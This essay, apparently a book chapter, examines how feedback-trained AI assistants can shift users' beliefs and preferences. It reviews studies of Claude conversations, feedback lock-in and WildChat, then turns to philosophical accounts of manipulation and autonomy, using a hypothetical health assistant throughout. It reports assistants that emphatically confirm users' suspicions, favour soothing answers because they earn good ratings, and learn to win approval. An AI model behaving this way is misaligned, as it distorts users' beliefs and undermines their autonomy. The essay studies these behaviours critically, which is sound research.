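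In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, examining 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation for the risk that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, or take over their moral judgements or important personal actions.

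A severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates were much higher on personal subjects. If moderate risks of any of these kinds are included, the rate is about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for those about health and wellness. Users looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, the assistant confirmed it emphatically, and they built on the answer. This was more common than the assistant inventing falsehoods, which it rarely did.

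Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, sometimes acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. In 0.018%, the user had done something the assistant suggested, such as sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs that the action went against their own values, often by expressing regret. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people seldom return to a chat to report what they regret. But even rare mistakes by the rating model could inflate rates this low. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points.

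This evidence comes from real use and concerns beliefs and actions that users mentioned. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's beliefs or preferences before the conversation and had no comparison group, so someone who left convinced that a colleague was spying on them might have reached the same conclusion without Claude. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because different people gave ratings, or because users became more willing to confide in the assistant.

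### Feedback from people who have already changed

Users' ratings could carry such changes into the next round of training. In the same sample, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average for conversations in which the user had acted against their own values. People apparently marked the assistant down when they noticed the harm, but those it had misled were often pleased with it. Training on these ratings could therefore reward misleading answers.

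A preference model doesn't necessarily reproduce users' preference for disempowering answers in full. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones by much. So this preference model did little to discourage them, but it didn't strongly favour them either, although raw user ratings might have suggested that it would.

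Training on changed users' feedback can enlarge a change or shrink it. Suppose the health company repeatedly retrains its assistant to fit users' current preferences, starting each time from a system that gives candid and soothing answers equally often. When users are close to evenly split, a one-point fall in their preference for candour lowers the assistant's share of candid answers by about 1/β points, where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting system. Let b be the number of points by which users' preference falls for each point the assistant's share falls. An initial fall of d points then settles at

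total fall = d / (1 − b/β),

provided that b/β lies between −1 and 1.

If people get used to soothing answers and come to want more of them, b is positive. With b at 0.25 and β at 0.5, an initial fall of 4 points ends as a fall of 8. With β at 0.1, b/β is 2.5, and the fall continues until the assistant gives almost no candid answers. But if candid answers had been frightening users out of wanting candour, giving fewer of them would let that preference recover, and b would be negative. With b at −0.25 and β at 0.5, the same initial fall ends at about 2.7 points. To predict which will happen, the company has to know how its answers affect people.

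In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that feedback between people and language models tends to reinforce existing beliefs. They are concerned with lock-in, in which a population keeps beliefs or values that it would otherwise have revised. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the average chance that a candid answer helps a patient. Everyone makes their own noisy measurements, and the users and the AI also learn from each other.

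Each belief has an estimate and a precision, which is one divided by the variance and measures confidence. A user combines their own evidence with the AI's belief by averaging the two estimates, each weighted by its precision, and adding the precisions:

user's new precision = precision of own evidence + λ₂ × AI's precision

AI's new precision = precision of own evidence + λ₁ × sum of the users' precisions

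Here λ₂ is how much users trust the AI, and λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from users. A value of 1 means fully accepting the other side's stated confidence, and 0 means ignoring it.

Double counting occurs because the users treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. The AI's confidence passes to N − 1 users at strength λ₂, and each passes it back at strength λ₁, so every round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.08, the factor is 0.64, and about 1% of the original confidence remains after ten round trips. With both trust levels at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and the original confidence grows about 38-fold after ten round trips without any new evidence.

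Qiu and colleagues prove that the beliefs converge on the truth when this factor is at most 1. The probability of convergence on the truth is zero when the factor is above 1. Confidence from repetition then grows exponentially, while the precision of real measurements grows only linearly, so chance errors in the early measurements become fixed in everyone's beliefs.

Whether the threshold is as easy to pass as it looks depends heavily on how trust changes with group size. If an AI averaged its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ would be about 1/(N − 1), and the factor would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than its own stated confidence warranted. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

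The model also concerns a question with a true answer, so it applies most directly to the beliefs behind derived preferences. If the health assistant and its users learned from each other how often candour helps, the users could all come to prefer soothing answers because of an error that nobody checked.

The researchers also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a language model play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum for changing people's minds. The same model played an authority that could read and summarise everyone's opinions. The agents repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their views. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and ended clustered near one end of the scale. The loop can therefore produce convergence, but the set-up made that likely because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence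 arrived from outside.

### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They reasoned that if models reinforce existing ideas, the ideas in users' messages should become less diverse, and the loss of diversity should speed up whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

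To measure diversity, they extracted over five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts in the same small clusters and everything in one large cluster at the top. For a pair of concepts u and v, let n(u, v) be the number of concepts in the smallest cluster containing both, and let n be the number in the whole tree. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of n / n(u, v)) / log n,

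where the average is over pairs of concepts drawn from users' messages. If the pairs typically have nothing in common, the score is near 1, and if they are identical, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, messages whose concepts always shared a cluster of 1,000 would score 0.5. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, diversity on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Across all topics, it fell for both. The evidence on new versions was more consistent. The trend on the main measure bent downwards at all three version changes in the data, although other measures gave unclear results for the last GPT-3.5 update. The researchers then examined the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and how they used the site. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures,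 but the effect was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

A sudden change in the trend is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences on what people write about change smoothly. But a new version differs from the old one in its abilities and style as well as its training data, and people may have used it for different tasks. Someone who starts asking for more help with sermons, for example, will write about fewer topics without having changed any beliefs. The data also don't show whether the new version was trained on feedback from people the old one had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

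Outside simulation, OpenAI's update and the projects that trained on reactions or modelled ratings provide direct evidence that systems learn to win approval. Randomised experiments show that conversations with AI can change attitudes and choices, though mostly when the conversation is meant to persuade and mostly for a short time. There is much less evidence that people changed in this way then change the system through their feedback. Sharma and colleagues' ratings show that people sometimes approve of an assistant that has misled them, and WildChat's falling diversity is consistent with a feedback loop, but neither shows the same influence passing from a system to its users and into the next system.

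The health company could test this. Suppose it had randomly assigned people in January either to use the assistant or to wait for it, and by June users favoured candour in 40% of their choices, compared with 62% for people still waiting. The company could fit a separate preference model to each group's June choices between the same stored answers, and use each model to train a new assistant from the same starting system. With β at 0.5 and an even starting mix, the assistant trained on users' choices would be candid about 31% of the time and the one trained on the waiting group's choices about 73%, so a 22-point difference between the groups would become a 42-point difference between the assistants. The company could then assign the two assistants at random to new users and see whether those users' preferences moved further apart.

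## Judging a change by how it came about

Suppose the company's experiments show that the assistant did move its users towards soothing answers. The company still has to decide whether that was objectionable. It could ask whether the new preference is better than the old one, but a user's answer would depend on when they were asked. A user who prefers candour in January would regard the change as a loss, but might be glad of it by June, when they prefer soothing answers.

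Neither the person's earlier opinion nor their later one is a good test. If a change is acceptable whenever the person approves of it afterwards, then any change thorough enough to produce that approval is acceptable. If it is acceptable only when the outcome appeals to the person beforehand, hardly anyone could come to value something new. An outsider, such as the company, could instead decide that patients ought to want candour. That may be right, especially if comforted patients skip treatment, but the company would then be deciding what its users should want. It would also judge two users with the same new preference alike, even if one had thought the matter through and someone had drugged the other.

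### Legitimacy as a matter of procedure

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposes judging a change in values by the process that produced it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that people's values do change, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came by its power and uses it, so an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins.

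Ammann's main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and eventually he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same preference, yet most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann explains this by self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

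She also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them video after video about its joys. Finley didn't set out to like jazz, and the recommender serves its owner's commercial interests, but nobody drugged or trapped Finley. Ammann thinks this change is only partly legitimate. Most influence by AI systems is probably more like Finley's case than Elsa's.

Ammann argues that, on this view, a system can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. For the second claim she draws on John Stuart Mill, who pointed out that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so need room to change their minds. They can lose that room through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When a school adopts grade averages, for example, students and teachers attend to what the grades measure and may stop noticing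 curiosity or wisdom. A preference model is also an explicit measure of what people value. If the health company's model scores answers only by how candid or soothing they are, a user who might have come to value help preparing questions for their doctor will rarely see an answer that offers it. The company wouldn't notice, because the figure in its records would stay at 70%.

So the company can't guarantee legitimacy by keeping every user's preferences as they were in January. But it doesn't have to promote every change that a user might welcome. Daniel's friends would have done nothing wrong by never mentioning jazz, but it would have been wrong for them to hide his records.

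### Reasons the person could assess

Self-determination is too vague for a company to measure. A company can more easily ask whether the influence worked through reasons the person could assess, whether it was open, whether the person could resist it or leave, and whether they can still revise the result. Philosophers have argued over similar questions while trying to define manipulation, which they usually distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) discusses several accounts, each of which has trouble with some familiar cases.

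| Account | Manipulation is influence that … | A case it explains | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | works without the person's deliberation | A subliminal advertisement, if these worked as people imagine | A guilt trip, which the person does think about |
| Hidden influence | the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice | Framing a choice so that one option seems safer | Nagging, which is hard not to notice |
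| Trickery | leads the person into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention | Iago's deception of Othello | A friend's honest threat to sulk |
| Pressure | makes refusal costly without forcing the person | Peer pressure to smoke | Misdirection that puts no pressure on anyone |

Bypassing reason is hard to define. If it means avoiding deliberation altogether, almost no ordinary manipulation qualifies. But a definition that covers every non-rational influence would include things few people would call manipulative. For example, a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may teach a smoker nothing new, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives little evidence of what they are like the rest of the year.

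The trickery account handles emotion better. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. So a health assistant may frighten a user about a dangerous symptom, but not about a harmless one. Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. A doctor who sincerely overestimates a risk and frightens a patient isn't manipulating them by the doctor's own standards, but might be by objective ones. The objective version is more useful to the company because the company can check whether an answer overstated a danger without deciding what the assistant believed.

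Checking each sentence for truth doesn't catch a misleading selection of facts, though. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. An assistant could falsely reassure a worried user by saying that most lumps are harmless without mentioning that a growing lump needs an examination. To measure the effect of this omission, the company could show the omitted facts to users who had moved from 70% to 40%. If they went back to 65%, most of the change had depended on the omission.

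Some changes are legitimate even though the person can't yet fully assess the reasons for them. Daniel couldn't judge what was good about jazz until he had learned to hear it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something valuable. The test should allow for such reasons, but then almost any influence could be defended as leading people towards a value they will appreciate later. Daniel's case is more convincing because he had an inkling of jazz's value himself and acted on it.

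### Openness and room to resist

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good but fallible indicator of manipulation, which seems about right. People can't consent to an influence they don't notice, and they may fail to resist one they would have rejected. This is the main attraction of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence. But some manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, is usually obvious. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, yet a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it.

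Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't fit their own account of coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option, because someone who notices a guilt trip and doesn't assent to it still has several.

They also ask what a person has to be unaware of. The health assistant's users know that they are talking to an AI, and they can read every word. They may not know that the assistant favours soothing answers because earlier users rated them highly. The company could explain this to a random half of new users. If the assistant shifted preferences by 8 points in that half and by 22 points in the other, much of its influence would depend on users not knowing how it chooses answers. The explanation might also make people distrust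 good answers, so the company should check whether an equally frank explanation of an assistant trained for accuracy has a similar effect. Asking users whether they noticed being influenced would be less reliable, since people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

Influence can be open and still be hard to resist. In their history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. An assistant that sounded hurt whenever a user asked for a blunt answer would apply the same kind of pressure. So would a company that made users give up years of stored medical history if they switched to a rival.

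Some influence is unavoidable, as defenders of mild influence sometimes point out. A surgeon has to describe an operation's chances somehow, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear "90% survive" than "10% die". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where some bumping is inevitable but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Likewise, every answer about a lump has some tone, but that doesn't justify choosing the tone that gets the best ratings.

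Being free to leave isn't enough either. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but by the time she had reason to leave, the cult had weakened her ability to recognize that reason.

Manipulation can also do good. A friend might use a guilt trip to keep someone from going back to an abusive partner. Many people would say the friend acted rightly overall, but that an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked. Failing one of these tests is therefore a reason to object to a change, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

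### Whether the person can revise the result

A person can choose to develop a desire and later lose control over whether she keeps it. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) uses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which an addiction researcher called Alice decides, after careful reflection, to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction directly. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of her desire for heroin.

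Mele concluded that someone governs their continued possession of a desire only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge that they should. The second condition allows for a parent who could never stop loving their child and has no wish to. But Elsa may also meet it, because if the cult was thorough, she can't stop loving jazz and never concludes that she should. In Mele's later theory, the origin of a desire also matters. A desire is compelled if, among other things, it arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for controlling their own mental life and so left them practically unable to shed it.

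The company shouldn't treat a lasting preference as a trapped one, since Daniel may love jazz for the rest of his life. A fairer check is to give the user a good reason to reconsider and see whether they respond. For example, if the value of help to the user has fallen to 1.5, they would choose candour 59% of the time, rather than 40%, when it is certain to help. They still respond to reasons, but weigh them differently from before. If they chose candour 40% of the time however much it would help, that would be more concerning. This check measures whether the user responds to reasons given their new preferences, and may not show whether they could return to the old ones.

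### Manipulation without intentions

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention. One is Noggle's, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) treats as the most significant. But some everyday cases seem manipulative without such an intention. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks have neglected her. They feel guilty, as if she had planned it, but she has no conscious intention of making them feel that way. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something, and being reckless about how one gets them to do it, is enough for manipulation.

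Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems through incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Engineers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If a path leads from the assistant's answer through the user's state of mind to a later rating, the assistant can affect its reward by changing that state. Such a path is a weaker condition than an influence incentive, which exists when every best policy changes the user's preferences. An incentive does not establish manipulation, because a system may never learn to exploit it. An untrained system could also manipulate someone by chance.

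Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that a system has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One way to look for intent is to run a simulation in which soothing answers stop winning approval and flattering ones start to. If the assistant switches to flattery during a conversation, it behaves as though it were planning to win approval. If it switches only after further training, the adaptation comes from the training process. If manipulation didn't require intent, a system that tried out answers at random would count as manipulative because of one bad answer. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and the definitions that Carroll and colleagues review often depend on what a system expects to happen, which is hard to determine for a language model.

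The law could look to people's intentions instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects resembles the law of negligence, and Michael Klenk has proposed a similar idea in philosophy. On his account, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to them.

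The assistant's intentions seem to matter little when judging the user's change. A user who loses the chance to weigh bad news is equally deprived of it whether or not the assistant planned this. Intent matters more for predicting what happens next, because a system that plans is likely to find another way when the company blocks one, much as Williams and colleagues' booking model did across training runs. Nobody has to answer for a change caused by bad luck, but users can object to the company even if nobody meant to change them, because it built the assistant, can study its effects and can retrain it.

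Harm is less useful for judging legitimacy. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But whether the user is better off with soothing answers depends on whether we ask the January user or the June user, and the procedural view was meant to avoid that problem. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid it, but would also condemn a tutoring system that a student uses to get better at maths. Harm still helps show how serious an illegitimate change is, particularly when the harm is clear by any standard, such as a missed cancer.

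### Upbringing, friendship and habit

These tests seem to rule out far too many changes. Parents teach children to value honesty long before the children can assess an argument for it. They do this largely through praise and example, which a small child hardly notices, and the child can't leave. Friends pass on their tastes without discussing them, and people grow fond of a street by walking down it every day. If all these changes are illegitimate, so are most people's preferences, including the January preference that the company might want to protect.

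The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a nearly as sweeping view, held by incompatibilists, that people don't govern themselves if causes outside their control determine their motives. But if such causes determine everyone's motives, this view gives no more reason to object to Elsa's change than to Daniel's.

The usual reply is that autonomy, or self-government, doesn't require people to create their own values from nothing, only to be able to assess them critically (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy, ethical*). Upbringing and relationships can give people this ability or take it away. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes theories on which relationships help cause autonomy from theories on which they are part of it. On either view, a friend who builds up someone's trust in their own judgement supports that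 person's autonomy even while changing their tastes, whereas an assistant that teaches users to distrust their own reading of their symptoms would undermine theirs.

Historical theories of autonomy add that how a preference developed matters. Their supporters often imagine psychological twins, two people with the same beliefs and desires. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a brainwasher implanted them in the other. If only one governs their own life, the difference must be in how they came to have those beliefs and desires.

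John Christman's original theory, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes and criticises, sets three conditions:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
- The reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

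Someone brought up to be honest can meet these conditions by looking back at how their parents taught them and finding nothing they would have resisted. The same goes for a taste picked up from a friend. Elsa doesn't meet them because the cult's drugs and techniques inhibited her reflection. These theories therefore explain why a change can be legitimate even if no argument led to it.

Tests that rely on people looking back at how they changed have more trouble when the process also shaped the standards people use to judge it. Weimer notes that a brainwasher could leave someone's ability to reflect intact but make the implanted values so central that the person judges everything else by them and rarely questions them. Requiring the person to endorse their own standards raises the same problem again, because the same process may have produced that endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of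 Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as the threat of an infinite regress.

Christman later replaced the condition about resistance. In the newer theory, as Quante (2012) describes it in *Autonomous by default*, the test is whether someone who reflected on how a trait arose would feel alienated from it, meaning that they couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of their life. Quante objects that it isn't clear how much alienation counts. If only deep alienation does, the condition is too weak, because people can pass while seriously at odds with the trait. Most people couldn't meet the condition if any alienation counted. Weimer adds that the imagined response depends on the person's present state of mind, so the theory has trouble distinguishing the psychological twins.

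Gradual adaptation is even harder to judge. People who live under oppressive conditions may unconsciously come to want only what those conditions allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls such cases hard because feminists disagree about whether they show reduced autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the kind of oppression usually discussed prevents reflection altogether. Months of slightly too comforting answers from an assistant would be even less likely to prevent it, so a user might pass Christman's tests even though the assistant had narrowed what they thought to ask for.

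Very young children raise the opposite difficulty. They have hardly any capacities for self-control, so it isn't clear what a parent could bypass. The main question is whether the child can later examine what they learned, and none of the theories here specifies exactly how well they must be able to do so. An adult user differs because they already have capacities that an assistant could bypass.

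### Three histories of the same shift

Suppose the health assistant's user went from 70% to 40% in one of three ways. In the first history, a doctor explained that the condition is mild and that the details would rarely change the treatment. In the second, the assistant gave months of soothing answers because users rated them well, and the user came to care less about knowing. In the third, the user slept badly for weeks and found bad news harder to bear. With invented values for the chance that candour helps (p), the value of that help (v) and the distress of candour (c), each history gives the same gap of −0.40.

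| | Talk with the doctor | Soothing answers | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | p fell from 0.5 to 0.1875 | v fell from 4 to 1.5 | c rose from 1.15 to 2.40 |
| Reasons the user could assess | The test results and what they mean | None for caring less about knowing | None, but nobody was trying to persuade the user |
| Openness | The doctor explained the purpose of the talk | The user didn't know why the assistant chose these answers | Nobody concealed anything |
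| Room to resist or leave | The user could get a second opinion | The user could ask for more detail, but didn't know what was missing | The user could only try to rest |
| Ability to revise | Good, if the condition worsens | Uncertain | Probably good after some sleep |
| Chance of choosing candour if p becomes 0.6 | 78% | 44% | 50% |

The doctor's influence is legitimate on these facts. It would be less legitimate if the doctor had shown impatience with questions and the user had stopped asking them to please the doctor. Even an honest human explanation can be selective, so the company shouldn't approve a change just because a doctor caused it.

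The user has a real reason to object to the soothing answers, even if every sentence was true and kind. The assistant chose them for their ratings, and the user had no chance to consider whether they wanted to become someone who asks less. This is closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's, since the user could still ask for a blunt answer and might well change back after a few weeks of fuller ones. The objection would be much weaker if the user had asked for gentle answers and known what the answers would leave out. Patients could make the same complaint about a doctor who comforted them for the sake of good reviews.

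If a user's preferences change because they are tired, the change is legitimate, since nobody manipulated them. But theories of autonomy usually also require competence, including some capacity for rational thought and self-control, so a choice made at midnight after weeks of poor sleep may be a poor guide to what the user wants in general. The company still shouldn't dismiss every choice a tired user makes. Most people are tired some of the time, and someone whose illness exhausts them for years is still entitled to ask for gentleness. But if the company learned that tired users give better ratings and began asking for feedback at midnight, it would be exploiting a weakness in their judgement, and any change that followed would be the result of manipulation.

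The preference model records the same fall from 70% to 40% in all three histories. Estimating p, v and c separately would distinguish the histories as described here, but it wouldn't show which change was legitimate. Soothing answers could also have lowered p by persuading the user that their condition was milder than it was, and the estimate would then be the same as after an honest talk with a doctor. To distinguish those two cases, the company needs to know what the user read, what the assistant left out and why it chose one answer over another.

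## Judging a change by what the person endorses

The company often won't know enough about how a change came about to judge it by its history. It has records of what the assistant wrote, but not of what the user's relatives said or what kept the user awake. It could instead ask the user whether they approve of the change. Asking takes little effort, and it can reveal something the history can't, since a user might follow an honest doctor's reasoning at every step and still wish they had stayed curious. The company can ask before or after the change, or try to work out what the user would say if they were better informed.

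### Approval beforehand

A smoker who asks a clinic to remove their craving gives a very good reason for changing a preference, because they know the craving well and have probably met people who lost it. Approval beforehand is also the only kind that lets a person prevent a change.

A person's endorsement is less useful when they can't know what they are approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and teaches them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way. Her main example is having a first child. Going to war is another, and living with a serious illness plausibly is too.

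Paul argues that ordinary decision theory can't guide such choices. To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a person needs a utility for each outcome, such as being a parent in a relationship that lasts or in one that fails. On her view, that utility depends largely on what the life would be like, which people estimate by imagining themselves living it. Someone who has never been a parent can't imagine this reliably. Statistics about other parents don't help enough, because they show how people react on average, and this person may react differently.

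Some philosophers reply that a person can know how good an experience will be without knowing how it will feel. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent fruit, can't imagine the taste, but they can ask friends who usually like the same food whether they enjoyed it. Mathony and Messerli found that people's forecasts of their own happiness were wrong about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. That would make the choices Paul describes difficult only in the way that ordinary choices are. But people can disapprove of a change even if they expect it to make them happier. A user might correctly predict in January that they would be happier if they stopped asking about their illness, and still hate the idea of becoming someone who doesn't ask.

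Paul's solution is to decide based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. A user could answer that question in January, but wanting to find out is weak evidence that the change will be good.

An uninformed refusal is also weak evidence about whether a change would be good, but it can still make it wrong for anyone else to cause the change. Someone who doesn't want children may be wrong about how they would feel as a parent, but that doesn't give anyone permission to make them one. Similarly, if the user said in January that they didn't want to become less curious, the company should not try to make them less curious just because they might end up enjoying it.

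Agnes Callard, whose idea of proleptic reasons helped to explain Daniel's route to jazz, thinks people acquire many values through what she calls aspiration, so it's a mistake to look for a single moment of decision. Aspirants work towards a value they only partly grasp and understand it better as they go. This suggests asking for approval in stages, but what the user will approve can change along with their preference. Suppose the user will accept a fall of up to 6 points from their current preference for candour, whatever that is at the time. They would approve each of five monthly falls of 6 points, from 70% to 40%, even if in January they would have rejected a total fall of more than 10. Callard's aspirants differ from this user because they start the process themselves and do the work, rather than agreeing to each step that someone else proposes.

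### Approval afterwards

An adult may be glad their parents made them practise the piano, even though they hated it at the time. They can now judge what playing well is worth to them, which they couldn't do as a child. Similarly, the June user knows what months of illness are like, which the January user could only guess at.

But people also come to approve of what they have had to accept. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster sees the process as unconscious and as relieving the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. In the usual telling, the fox thinks the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct that belief. The case is harder if the fox has lost its taste for sweet grapes, because someone who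 cares only about satisfying preferences would then see no loss in keeping the grapes from it. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't have them, so its indifference can't justify keeping them out of reach.

Philosophers who write about oppression and poverty have applied the idea to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, but concedes that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves. To limit the paternalism, she makes the capability the political goal and lets people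 choose whether to use it. For the health company, this would mean keeping candid answers easily available to users who have stopped asking for them.

Serene Khader doesn't think that adaptive preferences have to be unconscious or irrational. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, her definition has three parts:

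- The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing.
- We believe they might be persuaded to change it if they examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

Khader also describes how outsiders misread people. They may think someone who is making the best of bad options is getting what they want, mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, or overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. For example, a woman who risks HIV rather than anger her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety. The reviewer objects that the problem in cases like this is the options, not the preference, so it's unclear why anyone should call the preference adaptive.

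The company can check whether this objection applies by offering an answer that is both candid and kind. If the assistant's candid answers became blunter in spring, the user may have settled for soothing ones as the better of two poor options. If the user picks the new answer, they probably still want candour, and the company should make its candid answers kinder rather than conclude that the user has changed.

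People outside philosophy don't always regard adapting as a failure of reason either. *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often regarded adapted attitudes as rational, free and an expression of the person's identity. Popular opinion can't settle whether her preference is a good guide to policy, but it is a reason against assuming that she isn't thinking for herself.

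Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Suppose an injury ends a dancer's career and she comes to love teaching. Few people would advise her to keep longing for the stage. Bruckner judges an adaptation by whether the person endorses it on reflection, though he admits that the notion of reflection needs more work. Someone could reflect and still endorse circular preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. His defence shows that adaptation alone is no reason to object to a preference. Later approval may still be unreliable, because the same influence may have produced both the preference and the approval.

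### Approval on ideal reflection

Informed-preference theories are meant to avoid relying on either the earlier or the later person by using what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. For example, a user may be glad of soothing answers only because they believe a growing lump is harmless. They would no longer approve after an honest explanation, so on these theories their approval doesn't count. This is an advantage over simply asking the June user.

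In its simple form, the test gives an odd result for the health assistant, because a fully informed user would already know everything a candid answer could tell them and so would have no use for one. Peter Railton avoids this by asking what the person, if fully informed, would want their actual, uninformed self to want. The informed user could then recommend candour for their actual self, who doesn't know what the lump is.

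Knowing all the facts would include knowing what different lives are like, and nobody can live them all. Connie Rosati and David Sobel have both raised this problem. Living one life also affects how a person sees the next, so the order may matter. Suppose the user hears that early candour saved one patient and that bad news ruined another's last months. Hearing about the saved patient moves the user's preference for candour halfway from its current level to 100%, and hearing about the other moves it halfway to 0%.

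| Order of the stories | Start | After the first story | After the second story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved patient, then ruined months | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Ruined months, then saved patient | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

The user has the same information in both rows but ends up on opposite sides. If they reflect further by going over the stories repeatedly in the same order, the endpoints move further apart, to about 33% and 67%. Real people may be less suggestible than this, but anyone defending an informed-preference theory needs some reason to think that a person would end up in the same place whatever the order.

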